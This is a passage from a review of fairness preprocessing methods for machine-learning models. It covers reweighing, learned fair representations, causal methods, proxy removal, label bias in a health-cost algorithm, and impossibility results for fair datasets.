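| Learned fair representations | 0.601 | 4,664 | 0.786 | 161 | 1.000 | 1,000 |
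| Optimised preprocessing | 0.816 | 12,330 | 0.906 | 2,793 | 0.927 | 694 |

We can't learn anything about a model from either method's score, because researchers calculate this ratio from the labels in the dataset. Reweighing chooses its weights to make the ratio 1, so it would score 1.000 on any dataset that has both outcomes in both groups. The remover edits only features, so its score couldn't have changed. Oldfield and colleagues take the unchanged scores as a sign that preserving ranks is not enough to correct deep disparities, but this ratio can't show that.

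On COMPAS, the learned-representation method cut the number of positive labels from 2,795 to 161 out of 5,278 defendants. A positive label presumably means not reoffending, since about 53% of the original labels were positive and a smaller share of either group reoffended. The new labels would therefore record about 97% of defendants as reoffenders. The difference between the groups' positive rates shrank from 13.5 percentage points to 0.8, but mainly because so few positives were left, and the ratio between the rates didn't improve. On the German data, the method gave everybody a positive label, which makes the groups' rates equal but is useless to a lender. One likely reason is that a representation in which everyone looks alike satisfies the parity penalty, so a poor choice of a, b and c can push the method towards it.

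Oldfield and colleagues show one test on predictions, comparing logistic regression trained on Adult with and without reweighing. With reweighing, most of the fairness measures stayed closer to parity over the whole range of cut-offs, and balanced accuracy was about the same. This is evidence for reweighing, but it covers only one dataset and one type of model. Feldman and colleagues had earlier tested the predictions of three types of classifier on three datasets. They report that none of the classifiers had disparate impact when a dataset had passed their test for it, which checks how well an algorithm can predict the protected attribute from the other columns.

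### Does a fairer dataset give fairer predictions?

The largest test of predictions compares preprocessing with postprocessing, which here means setting a separate cut-off for each group. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly large census tables with 0.6 to 2.3 million records. For each dataset, they paired four standard model types with several fairness methods to make 20 combinations, and tried 50 settings of each.

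Models are hard to compare when one is more accurate and another is fairer. To compare them, Cruz and Hardt use a step they call unprocessing. They take each model's scores, including those of models trained to be fair, and choose the cut-offs that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. The resulting accuracy shows how good the underlying scores are. They then take the model with the best scores and choose new cut-offs that limit the gap in error rates between groups, repeating this for every size of gap from zero up.

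On every dataset, this one adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The result fits a 2016 theorem that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, setting separate cut-offs is close to the best possible way to equalise error rates. Cruz and Hardt mention known counterexamples but found no sign of them in their data. They did not test image or text data.

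Only one of the four methods, learned fair representations, was in the comparison. It could achieve high fairness, but with a large loss of accuracy. The other preprocessing method compared, a correlation remover, also offered poor trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. On two of the five census tasks, though, the most accurate scores came from a model trained on data treated with the correlation remover, so preprocessing can improve accuracy even when it isn't the best way to equalise error rates.

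The study measured fairness by equalised odds and did not directly test demographic parity, which reweighing, the remover and optimised preprocessing aim for. It also deliberately left out two of FairPrep's three datasets, COMPAS and German. Cruz and Hardt cite severe data-gathering problems in COMPAS. The German dataset has only 1,000 records, from 1973 to 1975, and its coding makes it impossible to recover a person's sex.

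A drawback of separate cut-offs is that, to make the error rates exactly equal, the developer may have to decide some cases by lottery in all groups but one. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a gap of five percentage points between the groups' error rates makes the lottery unnecessary.

### Four public services

Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) compared the approaches in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, using tasks from their work with governments and one public dataset. In each task, an organisation can help only a fixed number of people or places, so the model has to pick those at highest risk. Models trained only for accuracy had gaps of 30 to 100% in equal opportunity, the study's measure of fairness.

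They tried two kinds of preprocessing, deleting the protected attribute and duplicating or dropping training records until groups or outcomes had chosen proportions. Four of their six resampling methods give both groups the same share of positive outcomes. Reweighing is similar, but it equalises the share by weighting records.

| Task | Groups compared | Cases picked | Deleting the attribute | Resampling |
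|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who will be booked into jail within a year (Johnson County, Kansas) | Race | 500 | Slightly less fair | No recipe gave a fair result |
| Which housing will have a violation within a year (San Jose) | Median income | 500 | No effect | No recipe gave a fair result |
| Which pupils will not return to school (El Salvador) | Age relative to grade | 10,000 | Somewhat fairer, less precise | Many recipes helped |
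| Which school projects will miss their funding goal (DonorsChoose) | Poverty level | 1,000 | Somewhat fairer | Many recipes helped |

The two kinds of preprocessing worked or failed on the same tasks. Lamba and colleagues suggest that both may work by making group membership less useful to the model. In the crowdfunding task, one recipe set the share of positives to half in the protected group only, and the resulting model picked nobody from that group. The researchers found no way to predict which recipe would work.

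Separate cut-offs removed most of the gaps in all four tasks, with a negligible loss of precision. The researchers split the available places between the groups using results from an earlier period. With 100 places, for example, 75 might go to Black people and 25 to white people. Precision falls so little partly because many more people need help than the service can reach, so a high-risk person from one group can be replaced with an almost equally high-risk person from the other. The result might be different if a service had room for nearly everyone in need, or if a positive prediction led to a punishment.

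### Gains that stay in the training data

A third preprocessing approach deletes the records that make a dataset unequal. In *Trusting Fair Data*, Duong and Conrad (2024) use a genetic algorithm, which tries many subsets of the data and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. They aim to shrink the largest gap in positive rates between any two groups while removing as few records as possible.

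They noticed that an algorithm can score well here by deleting a whole group. In a toy dataset with three groups, the only inequality is in the third, which has one positive and one negative record. Deleting both records gives a perfect score, and so does deleting only the negative one. They therefore added a penalty for any subset that is missing a group.

On COMPAS, the method cut the gap in the training data from 21% to 1%, but kept only 54% of the records. On Adult, the gap fell from 17% to 5%, also with 54% of the records kept. With more weight on keeping data, the algorithm kept 99% of Adult, but the gap fell only to 16%.

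They then trained four types of model on the reduced data and tested them on untouched records. Fairness showed no clear trend in either direction, and in one experiment the predictions were significantly less fair than before. Duong and Conrad conclude that an improvement is guaranteed only in the training set, but they also describe the reduced datasets as reliable training data because the models did not get much worse. That eases concerns about using the reduced data, but it hardly justifies deleting almost half of the original.

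The untouched test records still contain the original differences between groups, so a model that relies on legitimate features will select people from the groups at different rates, as it did with the steady jobs. This resembles overfitting, except that it is the model's fairness that fails to carry over to new cases.

### Is the protected attribute available when the decision comes?

Defenders of preprocessing reply that separate cut-offs require knowing each person's race or sex when making a decision. Feldman and colleagues assume that the law bars employers from using the protected attribute in decisions. Many organisations also don't collect it. Defenders say preprocessing needs the attribute only while the developer prepares the data.

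That is true of reweighing, but generally not of the other three.

| Method | What it changes | Does each new case need its group? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | How much each training record counts | No |
| Disparate impact remover | Features | Yes, to find the person's rank within their group |
| Learned fair representations | Features | Yes, in the version that weights features differently for each group |
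| Optimised preprocessing | Features and labels | Yes, because the rule depends on the group |
| Separate cut-offs | Decisions | Yes |

If a developer repairs only the training data, the model evaluates new applicants incorrectly because their scores are still on the original scale. In the SAT example, a man with a score of 500 is near the top of his group, but 500 is barely above average on the repaired scale used to train the model.

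Lawyers and researchers may disagree about whether this matters. Calmon and colleagues write that giving a model the protected attribute may count as disparate treatment, the legal term for using such an attribute directly, even when the purpose is to reduce unequal outcomes. Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021), in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*, regard giving the attribute to the classifier as disparate treatment, but say that a preprocessor or postprocessor can use it. The legal objection to separate cut-offs largely disappears if they are right, but otherwise also applies to most preprocessing.

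Feldman and colleagues suggest that one way to avoid needing each person's race is to rank people within another category related to race. They compare this to the Texas rule that admits the top ten percent of every high school class to the University of Texas. The university needs to know each applicant's school, but not their race.

### When theory favours preprocessing

Khodadadian and colleagues also prove that preprocessing can do better than postprocessing. They compare two additions to a trained classifier. A preprocessor changes a person's features before they reach the classifier, and a postprocessor changes the classifier's yes-or-no answer using only that answer and the person's group.

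A preprocessor can imitate any postprocessor if the classifier always rejects one set of features and always accepts another. For example, if the postprocessor turns 20% of group A's acceptances into rejections, the preprocessor can give 20% of those applicants the features that the classifier always rejects. The preprocessor also has access to each applicant's original features, so it can use them to select which applicants to change. Khodadadian and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the most accurate preprocessor is more accurate than any postprocessor and less discriminatory than the most accurate postprocessor.

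The proof doesn't contradict Cruz and Hardt, because their postprocessor uses the model's risk scores and can tell a borderline applicant from a clear rejection, while the postprocessor in the proof has only its yes-or-no decisions. The preprocessor in the proof also differs from methods that clean a training set. It rewrites each new applicant's record to get a particular answer, so it is in effect a second classifier that runs before the first.

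Preprocessing still makes sense for someone who publishes a dataset and will never see the models that others train on it, because they can't set those models' cut-offs. Calmon and colleagues point out that preprocessing can be part of releasing data.

### Causal methods

The four methods treat all differences in outcomes between groups the same way, whatever their cause. Causal methods try to remove only the differences with unfair causes. In *CausalPre*, Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025) use the example of hiring for manual labour, where men are more likely to get the job than women of the same strength. Strength is relevant to the work, so an employer may consider it even if it differs between men and women. They call such features admissible, and aim for sex to affect hiring only through them.

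Earlier methods usually needed a diagram of which features cause which, and for most datasets nobody has one. CausalPre requires only that the analyst sort the columns into sensitive ones such as sex, inadmissible ones that reveal sensitive information, admissible ones, and the rest. The program then works in steps:

1. It measures how strongly each pair of columns is related.
2. It collects related columns into small, overlapping sets, which keeps the calculation manageable.
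3. It links the label only to admissible columns and the rest, choosing those most strongly related to it.
4. It draws a new table of the same length from these relationships.

The transformed data should keep realistic variation. Zheng and colleagues point out that some older methods remove the bias in hiring data by making every man a strong candidate and every woman a weak one, which falsifies the applicants' qualifications and makes the hiring decisions look justified.

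Like Duong and Conrad, they tested models on untouched data, but they got better results. On a census dataset with 196,130 records, discrimination fell by 77% for logistic regression, 69% for random forests and 59% for a neural network, while the AUROC fell by less than 0.7%. They suggest that discrimination fell less for the stronger models because these models pick up more detailed correlations, including spurious ones. On the smaller COMPAS dataset, results varied more between splits. A second version of the method lets the user mix some of the original pattern back in to gain accuracy, but on two of the three datasets even a 1% share of the original could leave some discrimination.

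These figures can't be compared with the ratios in the FairPrep table. The measure compares groups among people with the same admissible features, so a hiring gap that comes from strength doesn't count as discrimination. An analyst who counts a questionable feature, such as university prestige, as admissible gets a better score without making anything fairer. The guarantee also assumes that the model closely matches its training data, which real models do only approximately.

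*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) goes further and aims at an imagined world in which the protected attribute has no causal effect on the features or the outcome. It simulates a real world with such effects and a fair one without them, then tests whether two existing preprocessing methods, fairadapt and warping, can make data from the first resemble data from the second. The aim is to avoid both the conflict between fairness and accuracy and the conflict between fairness measures. This is mathematically plausible, because the measures conflict when base rates are unequal, and without these effects the base rates would be equal. But a lender's actual borrowers still have the unequal incomes that preprocessing removed from the data, and those incomes affect who can repay.

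## How much useful information is lost when proxies are removed?

Removing information about race or sex usually removes other useful information too. Masking everything but the lungs on X-rays weakened the race signal but also lowered diagnostic accuracy, and learned fair representations lost a lot of accuracy. Better methods could avoid some of these losses, but others are mathematically unavoidable.

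### The smallest possible loss

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that any model that satisfies demographic parity must make a minimum number of mistakes. If p is a group's base rate, and its error is the share of its members for whom the model is wrong, then

error in A + error in B ≥ | p(A) − p(B) |

Let r be the share of people the model marks as positive. Under demographic parity, r is the same in both groups.

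1. In a group with base rate p, the model must be wrong about at least |p − r| of the people, because it has marked that many too many or too few.
2. The two errors therefore sum to at least |p(A) − r| + |r − p(B)|, and going from p(A) to p(B) by way of r can't be shorter than going there directly.

Among the hundred people, the base rates are 60% in group A and 20% in group B, so the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 40 percentage points under any model with demographic parity. Picking 40% of each group can split the error evenly. If the model picks 60% of each, A may have no errors, but B has an error rate of at least 40%. At least one group always has an error rate of 20% or more. The original model ignored parity and was wrong about 12 people in A and 4 in B. Its error rates sum to 32 points, so this fairly ordinary model has a lower total than any model with demographic parity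 could.

The overall error rate can be low even when this loss of accuracy is large, because the bound counts both groups equally while the overall rate weights them by size. If group B were 1% of the population, a model that picked 60% of each group could be wrong about 40% of B and still have an overall error rate of 0.4%.

The bound holds even for a developer with perfect information about everyone. It therefore comes from parity itself, and it applies to anyone who removes information until no model can tell the groups apart. If the groups' rates of positive predictions may differ by d, the bound falls to the base-rate gap minus d, by the same proof. For example, with a base-rate gap of 40 points, if 50% are picked in A and 30% in B, the errors must sum to at least 20 points.

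Equal opportunity and equalised odds let the rates of positive predictions follow the base rates, so the bound does not apply to them, and a model that makes no errors satisfies both. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) concludes that the loss of accuracy depends on the fairness measure. Measures like demographic parity tend to reduce accuracy, while a developer can often equalise error rates with little or no loss.

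### What else a postcode reveals

Proxies often contain useful information. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, give the example of a lender that knows its applicants' postcodes. A postcode can reveal race, but it can also show that an applicant lives in a town whose only large factory is about to close. The closure affects the applicant's ability to repay but doesn't show in their current wealth. If the lender deletes the postcode, it loses both pieces of information.

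Zheng, Jiang and Tan, who also developed CausalPre, designed their new method, LatentPre, to keep the economic information without the racial information. It assumes that a hidden factor, such as the local economy, influences both the postcode and the risk of default but is independent of race. LatentPre estimates this factor for each record, uses the estimates to recalculate how the columns are related, and repeats both steps until the results stabilise. It then adjusts the training data so that the hidden factor can affect the outcome but the postcode cannot.

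They tested two situations. In one, a cautious analyst forbids useful features because their role is unclear. In the other, useful features are missing from the dataset. They picked the features at random (one each for Adult and COMPAS, six for a larger census dataset) and tested the trained models on untouched records.

| Dataset | Useful features forbidden: fall in discrimination | Loss of AUROC | Useful features missing: fall in discrimination | Loss of AUROC |
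|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80% | 0.2% | 75% | 0.4% |
| COMPAS | 46% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Larger census dataset | 77% | 4.2% | 83% | 2.6% |

These results use the same measure of discrimination as CausalPre, so they don't contradict the bound, which is about demographic parity. Zheng and colleagues say the gain on COMPAS was smaller because its useful features are strongly related to the protected ones and because a powerful model can learn chance patterns from only 6,130 records. When they enlarged the processed dataset by repeated sampling, they got a result comparable to the others.

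The method's main weakness is its assumption that the hidden factor is independent of race. If factories mostly close in towns where one racial group lives, part of the real economic risk is related to race, and the method omits that part. A lender would lose money by ignoring that risk, so someone has to decide whether the lender should bear the cost.

### Deleting a feature that adds nothing

The postcode contained information that no other column did. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that deleting a feature can hurt accuracy even when the feature contains nothing new.

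In a version of their example, the outcome is 2a + 2b, where a and b are two legitimate features. A spurious feature s equals a + kb, so anyone who knows a and b can calculate it. The training set has one person, with a = 1, b = 0, s = 1 and an outcome of 2. Many models fit this person perfectly, and training tends to find the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum.

Without s, that model is 2a. It gives b no weight because b was zero in training. With s, the model is a + s, since two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 2. But s contains b, so this model gives b a weight of k even though the training data had no information about b's effect. For a new person with a = 1 and b = 1, the correct answer is 4.

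| k | s for the new person | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Deleting s makes the prediction worse when k is 1 and better when k is −1. The effect depends on whether s happens to be related to b in the same direction as the outcome is, and the training data contain no information about that. Khani and Liang also prove that the relationship between s and the outcome is not enough to determine whether deletion will help or hurt. It can do either even in a perfectly balanced dataset, where s and the outcome are unrelated.

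The proofs are for linear models with more features than training examples. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the difference between the two kinds of model shrank as the training set grew. To see who gains and loses, Khani and Liang trained a small neural network on 1,000 celebrity photos to predict whether the person was wearing lipstick. One version also took as input whether the person was wearing earrings.

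| Person is wearing | Share of photos | Accuracy with earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by only one point, but it rose by 26 points for the smallest group and fell by 11 points for people wearing both. Many developers would accept that trade-off.

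Deciding whether to remove proxies is harder for a filter that detects abusive comments. Khani and Liang replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", with a placeholder, so that the filter could not treat a comment as abusive just because it mentioned a group. This made the filter fairer by the usual measures, and the largest gap between terms in the share of abusive comments caught fell from 70 to 28 percentage points. But among comments containing "gay", the filter's accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments and fell by 40 points on abusive ones. A gay user would have fewer comments wrongly flagged but would see more abuse.

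Some of the lost accuracy can be recovered. Khani and Liang used the network with the earrings feature to label 50,000 more photos, then trained a network without the feature on those labels and the original ones. The second network's overall accuracy was 83.2%, and it still classified 58.7% of the earrings-only group correctly. The same method did little for the comment filter. One reason is that some comments are abusive only when aimed at a particular group, so the filter needed the deleted word to recognise them. Another is that human raters had labelled comments such as "username is gay" as toxic, so the filter lost some accuracy when it stopped agreeing with them.

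### When the model needs to know race

Some researchers argue that it is a mistake to delete even the protected attribute. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) say that a preference for fairness should change how people use a prediction, for instance through separate cut-offs, but not the prediction model. They simulated college admissions with data from a national study of American pupils that began in 1988. Inside Higher Ed explains that the procedure that used race admitted a more diverse class than the race-blind one, and fewer students who later got low grades. The same test score could correspond to different college grades for Black and white students, but a race-blind model has to interpret that score the same way for both groups. American colleges can no longer easily act on this result, since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions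 at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in June 2023.

In medicine, the same problem arises when the records are worse for one group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. A family history of colorectal cancer normally indicates a higher risk. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported one, compared with 8.4% of white participants, although Black participants had more colorectal cancer. Black participants were also more likely not to know their family history.

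White participants who reported a family history of the cancer had 1.74 times the odds of developing it within ten years, compared with those who did not. Among Black participants the ratio was 0.98, so family history had almost no predictive value. A race-blind model had to use one figure for everyone, 1.26. It therefore treated a blank family history as too strong a sign of low risk in Black patients and underestimated their risk.

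Adding race barely changed the AUROC, which rose from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants and from 0.606 to 0.613 overall. But among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the share who were Black rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. A developer who looked only at the AUROC would probably conclude that deleting race was harmless, but deleting it would move many Black patients out of the group that doctors are most likely to screen.

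Using race does not always help. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, tested models with and without race on 4,230 surgical patients. They conclude that including race made the predictions fairer by several measures. The predicted risks matched Black patients' actual risks much better, and the share of recurrences the model missed fell from 12.0% to 9.2% in Hispanic patients. However, the share missed rose from 3.1% to 7.9% in white patients, the largest gap in false positive rates between groups grew from 5.6 to 17.8 points, and the estimated clinical benefit for Black patients fell slightly. Many of these differences are within the margin of error.

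Critics also worry that race-adjusted algorithms may direct more attention to white patients than to minorities, a warning that *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) quotes from a 2020 article. Other objections are that race is a social category, that nobody has shown it to cause the illness, and that many people find its use offensive. The economist Charles Manski and colleagues reply that prediction needs only a statistical link, not a cause. That answers the objection about causes, but it doesn't show that the link will stay the same or that patients will accept the use of race.

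A third option is to measure whatever race is standing in for. In *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025), adding race to a model of lung function that already used height reduced the average error for Black people by 29.5% in an American health survey. After the researchers added sitting height and waist size, race reduced the error by only 0.9%, though this rose to 10.7% when they also added immigration status. In British data, race still reduced the error by 24.8% after they added all of these. So better measurements can replace some of the information in race, but how much depends on the population.

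### What if the recorded outcome is wrong?

All these losses are measured against recorded outcomes, which may be biased. Suppose that 30 people in each group had the outcome, but the records missed 20 of those in group B. A model that correctly picks the 30 people in each group satisfies demographic parity and makes no mistakes. According to the records, though, it is wrong about 20 of B's 50 people. This 40% error is exactly the minimum that Zhao and Gordon's bound requires, but it comes entirely from the missing records.

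Label bias can make a worse model look more accurate. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* describes an experiment by Wick and colleagues, who gave the test cases simulated fair labels and found that fairness and accuracy rose together.

The best-known real case comes from a 2019 audit by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. American hospitals and insurers use prediction tools to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nurses and appointments. By industry estimates, these tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. The audit covered one widely used tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% were automatically identified for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

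The tool did not use race. It used insurance claims, which include age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

The tool was supposed to find people who needed care, but patients with the same score were not equally sick. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia at the same score. A tool that predicts cost accurately underestimates how sick Black patients are because less money is spent on them than on white patients with the same needs. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black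 patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. Possible causes include difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

Ordinary cleaning would not have found this, because every recorded cost could be correct. Obermeyer and colleagues tested changing the label. They trained three models in the same way, without race, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients each model rated as highest risk.

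| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Judged by how well it predicts cost, the last model lost about a quarter of its accuracy in becoming fairer, but it found 41% more illness than the cost model did.

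In the audit's most quoted result, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no model would know in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve. Doctors had corrected little of the problem, since 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection among patients with similar scores.

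The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company to replace the label with a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The sample, features and training procedure stayed the same. Changing the label is a kind of preprocessing, but someone had to ask what the label was supposed to measure.

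The new label, which relies on diagnoses, may also understate illness in people with poor access to care, because doctors can only record a condition in patients they see. The blood tests support the audit's main finding, but they cover only patients who have been tested.

### When deleting a proxy makes predictions better

When labels are biased, keeping a proxy can also make predictions of the true outcome worse. Suppose police catch half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a fifth in another. Someone with two arrests has probably committed about four offences if they live in the first neighbourhood and about ten if they live in the second. If past behaviour only partly predicts future behaviour, the person in the first neighbourhood is more likely to be arrested again, because police there catch a larger share of offences, but less likely to commit another offence. Adding neighbourhood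 to a model trained on arrests therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give a rule for when removing a feature helps. If, among people who are alike on the other features, the feature rises with the recorded outcome but falls with the true one, or the reverse, leaving it out generally improves predictions of the true outcome. The rule assumes that the feature has a straight-line effect on the prediction.

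The first direction can be calculated from the data, but the second depends on an outcome that often goes unrecorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had real arrest records for 25,918 felony cases, but they had to simulate the offending. Which model performed better depended on how strongly they assumed neighbourhood was related to crime.

### How to tell whether the loss is real

A developer who has a second measurement of the outcome can compare a model's accuracy on both, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with illness and cost. If a fairer model is less accurate on the recorded outcome but more accurate on the better measurement, it has become worse only at predicting the record. The second measurement need not cover everyone. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least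 biased of the three health labels.

The loss is more likely to be real if the groups still differ on the better measure and the fairness criterion requires equal rates of positive predictions. Zhao and Gordon's bound then gives the minimum loss. Under other fairness criteria, a loss may just mean that the model lacks good data, in which case adding features can improve both accuracy and fairness.

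In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied American property taxes, which depend on officials' estimates of what homes are worth. Officials usually have little data, so their estimates tend towards the local average, and owners of cheap homes pay too much tax. The researchers used 26 million sales from 95% of US counties to simulate better estimates. Adding features made the estimates more accurate in most cases, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. Census data on neighbourhood income and education, which a cautious developer might delete as proxies for race, would make the estimates both fairer and more accurate in hundreds of counties.

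Property tax is a favourable case because the sale price is close to what officials want to predict, existing estimates could be much better, and a perfect estimate would be perfectly fair. Smith and colleagues leave open whether much better models would eventually face a trade-off. Criminal justice has no record of the true outcome as good as a sale price, so when a method loses half a percent of AUROC on COMPAS, researchers can't tell from the dataset whether it also became worse at predicting who reoffends.

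## Can a dataset be made fair once, for every later use?

Developers have to check every new model for fairness, which takes time and good outcome data. It would be much easier to treat a dataset once and then let anyone train any model on it. Zemel and colleagues hoped that a learned fair representation would make this possible, because it could "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier".

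Zemel and colleagues tested the idea by using one representation for two tasks. They built it from Adult, a US census dataset, to hide people's sex and help predict income, then used it to predict age. Accuracy fell by less than 7% compared with a model trained on the ordinary features, and the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions fell by more than 97%. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) also report fair predictions on new tasks in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*. But Zemel and colleagues changed only the task and kept the same census dataset, so their test could not show what happens with a different population.

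### Why no dataset is fair for every population

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) that no useful dataset can guarantee fairness for every population, even by demographic parity, which ignores the true outcome. Any rule that uses the prepared data and doesn't give everybody the same answer will violate demographic parity in some population.

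1. Some member of group A and some member of group B must get different answers. If every member of A got the same answer as every member of B, the rule would give everybody the same answer.
2. Imagine a population in which half of the people have the first person's record and half have the second person's.
3. In that population, the rule picks everybody in one group and nobody in the other. The gap in positive rates is 100 percentage points, the largest possible.

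A dataset is therefore safe for every population only if all its records look the same, and nobody can predict anything from such a dataset.

Less extreme populations also cause problems. Suppose the prepared data record only whether each person has a steady job, and half of each group has one. Any lending rule based only on these data satisfies demographic parity. The lender then opens a branch in a town whose main employer hires mostly from group A, and among the applicants there, 70% of group A and 40% of group B have steady jobs. If the lender approves people with steady jobs, the groups' approval rates now differ by 30 percentage points, although neither the rule nor the data preparation has changed. A difference like this between the population in the training data and the one the model is used on is called distribution shift.

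Lechner and colleagues give the example of a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. The example is a little misleading, because demographic parity compares rates within each group, so a change in the groups' sizes alone doesn't break the guarantee. The guarantee fails when the branch's applicants are different kinds of people from the members of their groups in the training set.

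### One dataset, two tasks

Equalised odds compares error rates, so whether a rule satisfies it depends on the outcome being predicted. Lechner and colleagues show that this causes a problem even if the population never changes. Suppose one dataset allows perfect predictions of two different outcomes, and every rule that anyone could build from it satisfies equalised odds for both. Then the groups must have equal base rates for both outcomes. (The proof needs an exception that they don't mention, for two outcomes that are exact opposites.)

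For example, the lender uses the data on the hundred people to predict who will repay. In group A, 30 of the 50 people will repay, and in group B, 10 of the 50 will. An employer uses the same data to predict who will stay in a job for a year.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will repay and stay | 24 | 8 |
| Will repay but not stay | 6 | 2 |
| Will stay but not repay | 4 | 8 |
| Neither | 16 | 32 |

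The data allow a rule that perfectly predicts who will stay in a job, and a lender could use it to grant loans. In each group, it would pick 80% of the people who repay and 20% of those who don't, so it satisfies equalised odds. If the employer hired with the perfect rule for predicting repayment, it would pick 24 of the 28 people in group A who would stay (86%), but only 8 of the 16 in group B (50%).

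Different numbers wouldn't satisfy both rules either. Both can be met only if the four kinds of people appear in the same proportions in both groups, which would mean that the same share of each group repays. But the base rates are 60% and 20%.

A lender who only wanted accuracy would have no reason to use the employer's rule. A rule that predicts repayment perfectly makes no errors, so it satisfies equalised odds on the loan task. The theorem is about users who want to discriminate and will choose whichever rule lets them. That is a demanding standard, but a guarantee for "any classification algorithm" must cover such users. Perfect prediction is also rare, and Lechner and colleagues leave open how large the unfairness must be when predictions are good but imperfect.

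### Why nobody can approve features one at a time

Lechner and colleagues show that going through a dataset's columns and deleting the unfair ones can fail to make it fair, because a column's effect depends on the other columns. In one of their examples, eight people have two yes-or-no features, which we can call renting a home and owning a car.

| Person | Group | Outcome | Rents | Owns a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
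| 1 | A | positive | yes | yes |
| 2 | A | positive | no | no |
| 3 | B | positive | yes | no |
| 4 | B | positive | no | yes |
| 5 | A | negative | yes | yes |
| 6 | A | negative | no | no |
| 7 | B | negative | yes | no |
| 8 | B | negative | no | yes |

Exactly half of the people in each combination of group and outcome rent, and exactly half own a car, so neither fact alone can be used to discriminate between the groups. But in group A the two answers always match, and in group B they never do. A rule that picks people whose answers match therefore picks all of group A and nobody from group B. Checking each column separately would miss this, just as balancing single words misses patterns in pairs of words.

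This user wanted to discriminate. For a user who only wants accuracy, the same feature can make decisions fairer or less fair. In an example based on the construction in their proof, each group has 20 people who won't repay. The lender's features identify all of them except four people in group A, whose records are identical to those of a larger number of applicants who will repay. The lender accepts everyone with that record, so the false positive rate is 20% in group A and 0% in group B. If the lender then learns how long people have been in their current job, and this separates the four from the rest, both rates are zero.

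Suppose there is also a second cluster, which contains four people from group B who won't repay and which the new feature can't split. Without the new feature, the false positive rate is 20% in both groups. With it, the rate is 0% in group A and 20% in group B. The new feature makes the lender more accurate in both cases, but in the second it makes the decisions less fair. Lechner and colleagues prove that nearly any feature can make decisions fairer or less fair, depending on the population and the other features.

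For other users, the direction of an extra feature's effect is certain. It never protects people from a user who wants to discriminate, because it only gives that user more options, and it never hurts when the user is looking for a fair rule, because that user can ignore it. People who disagree about whether to delete proxies may therefore be imagining different users.

### What is possible when the population stays the same

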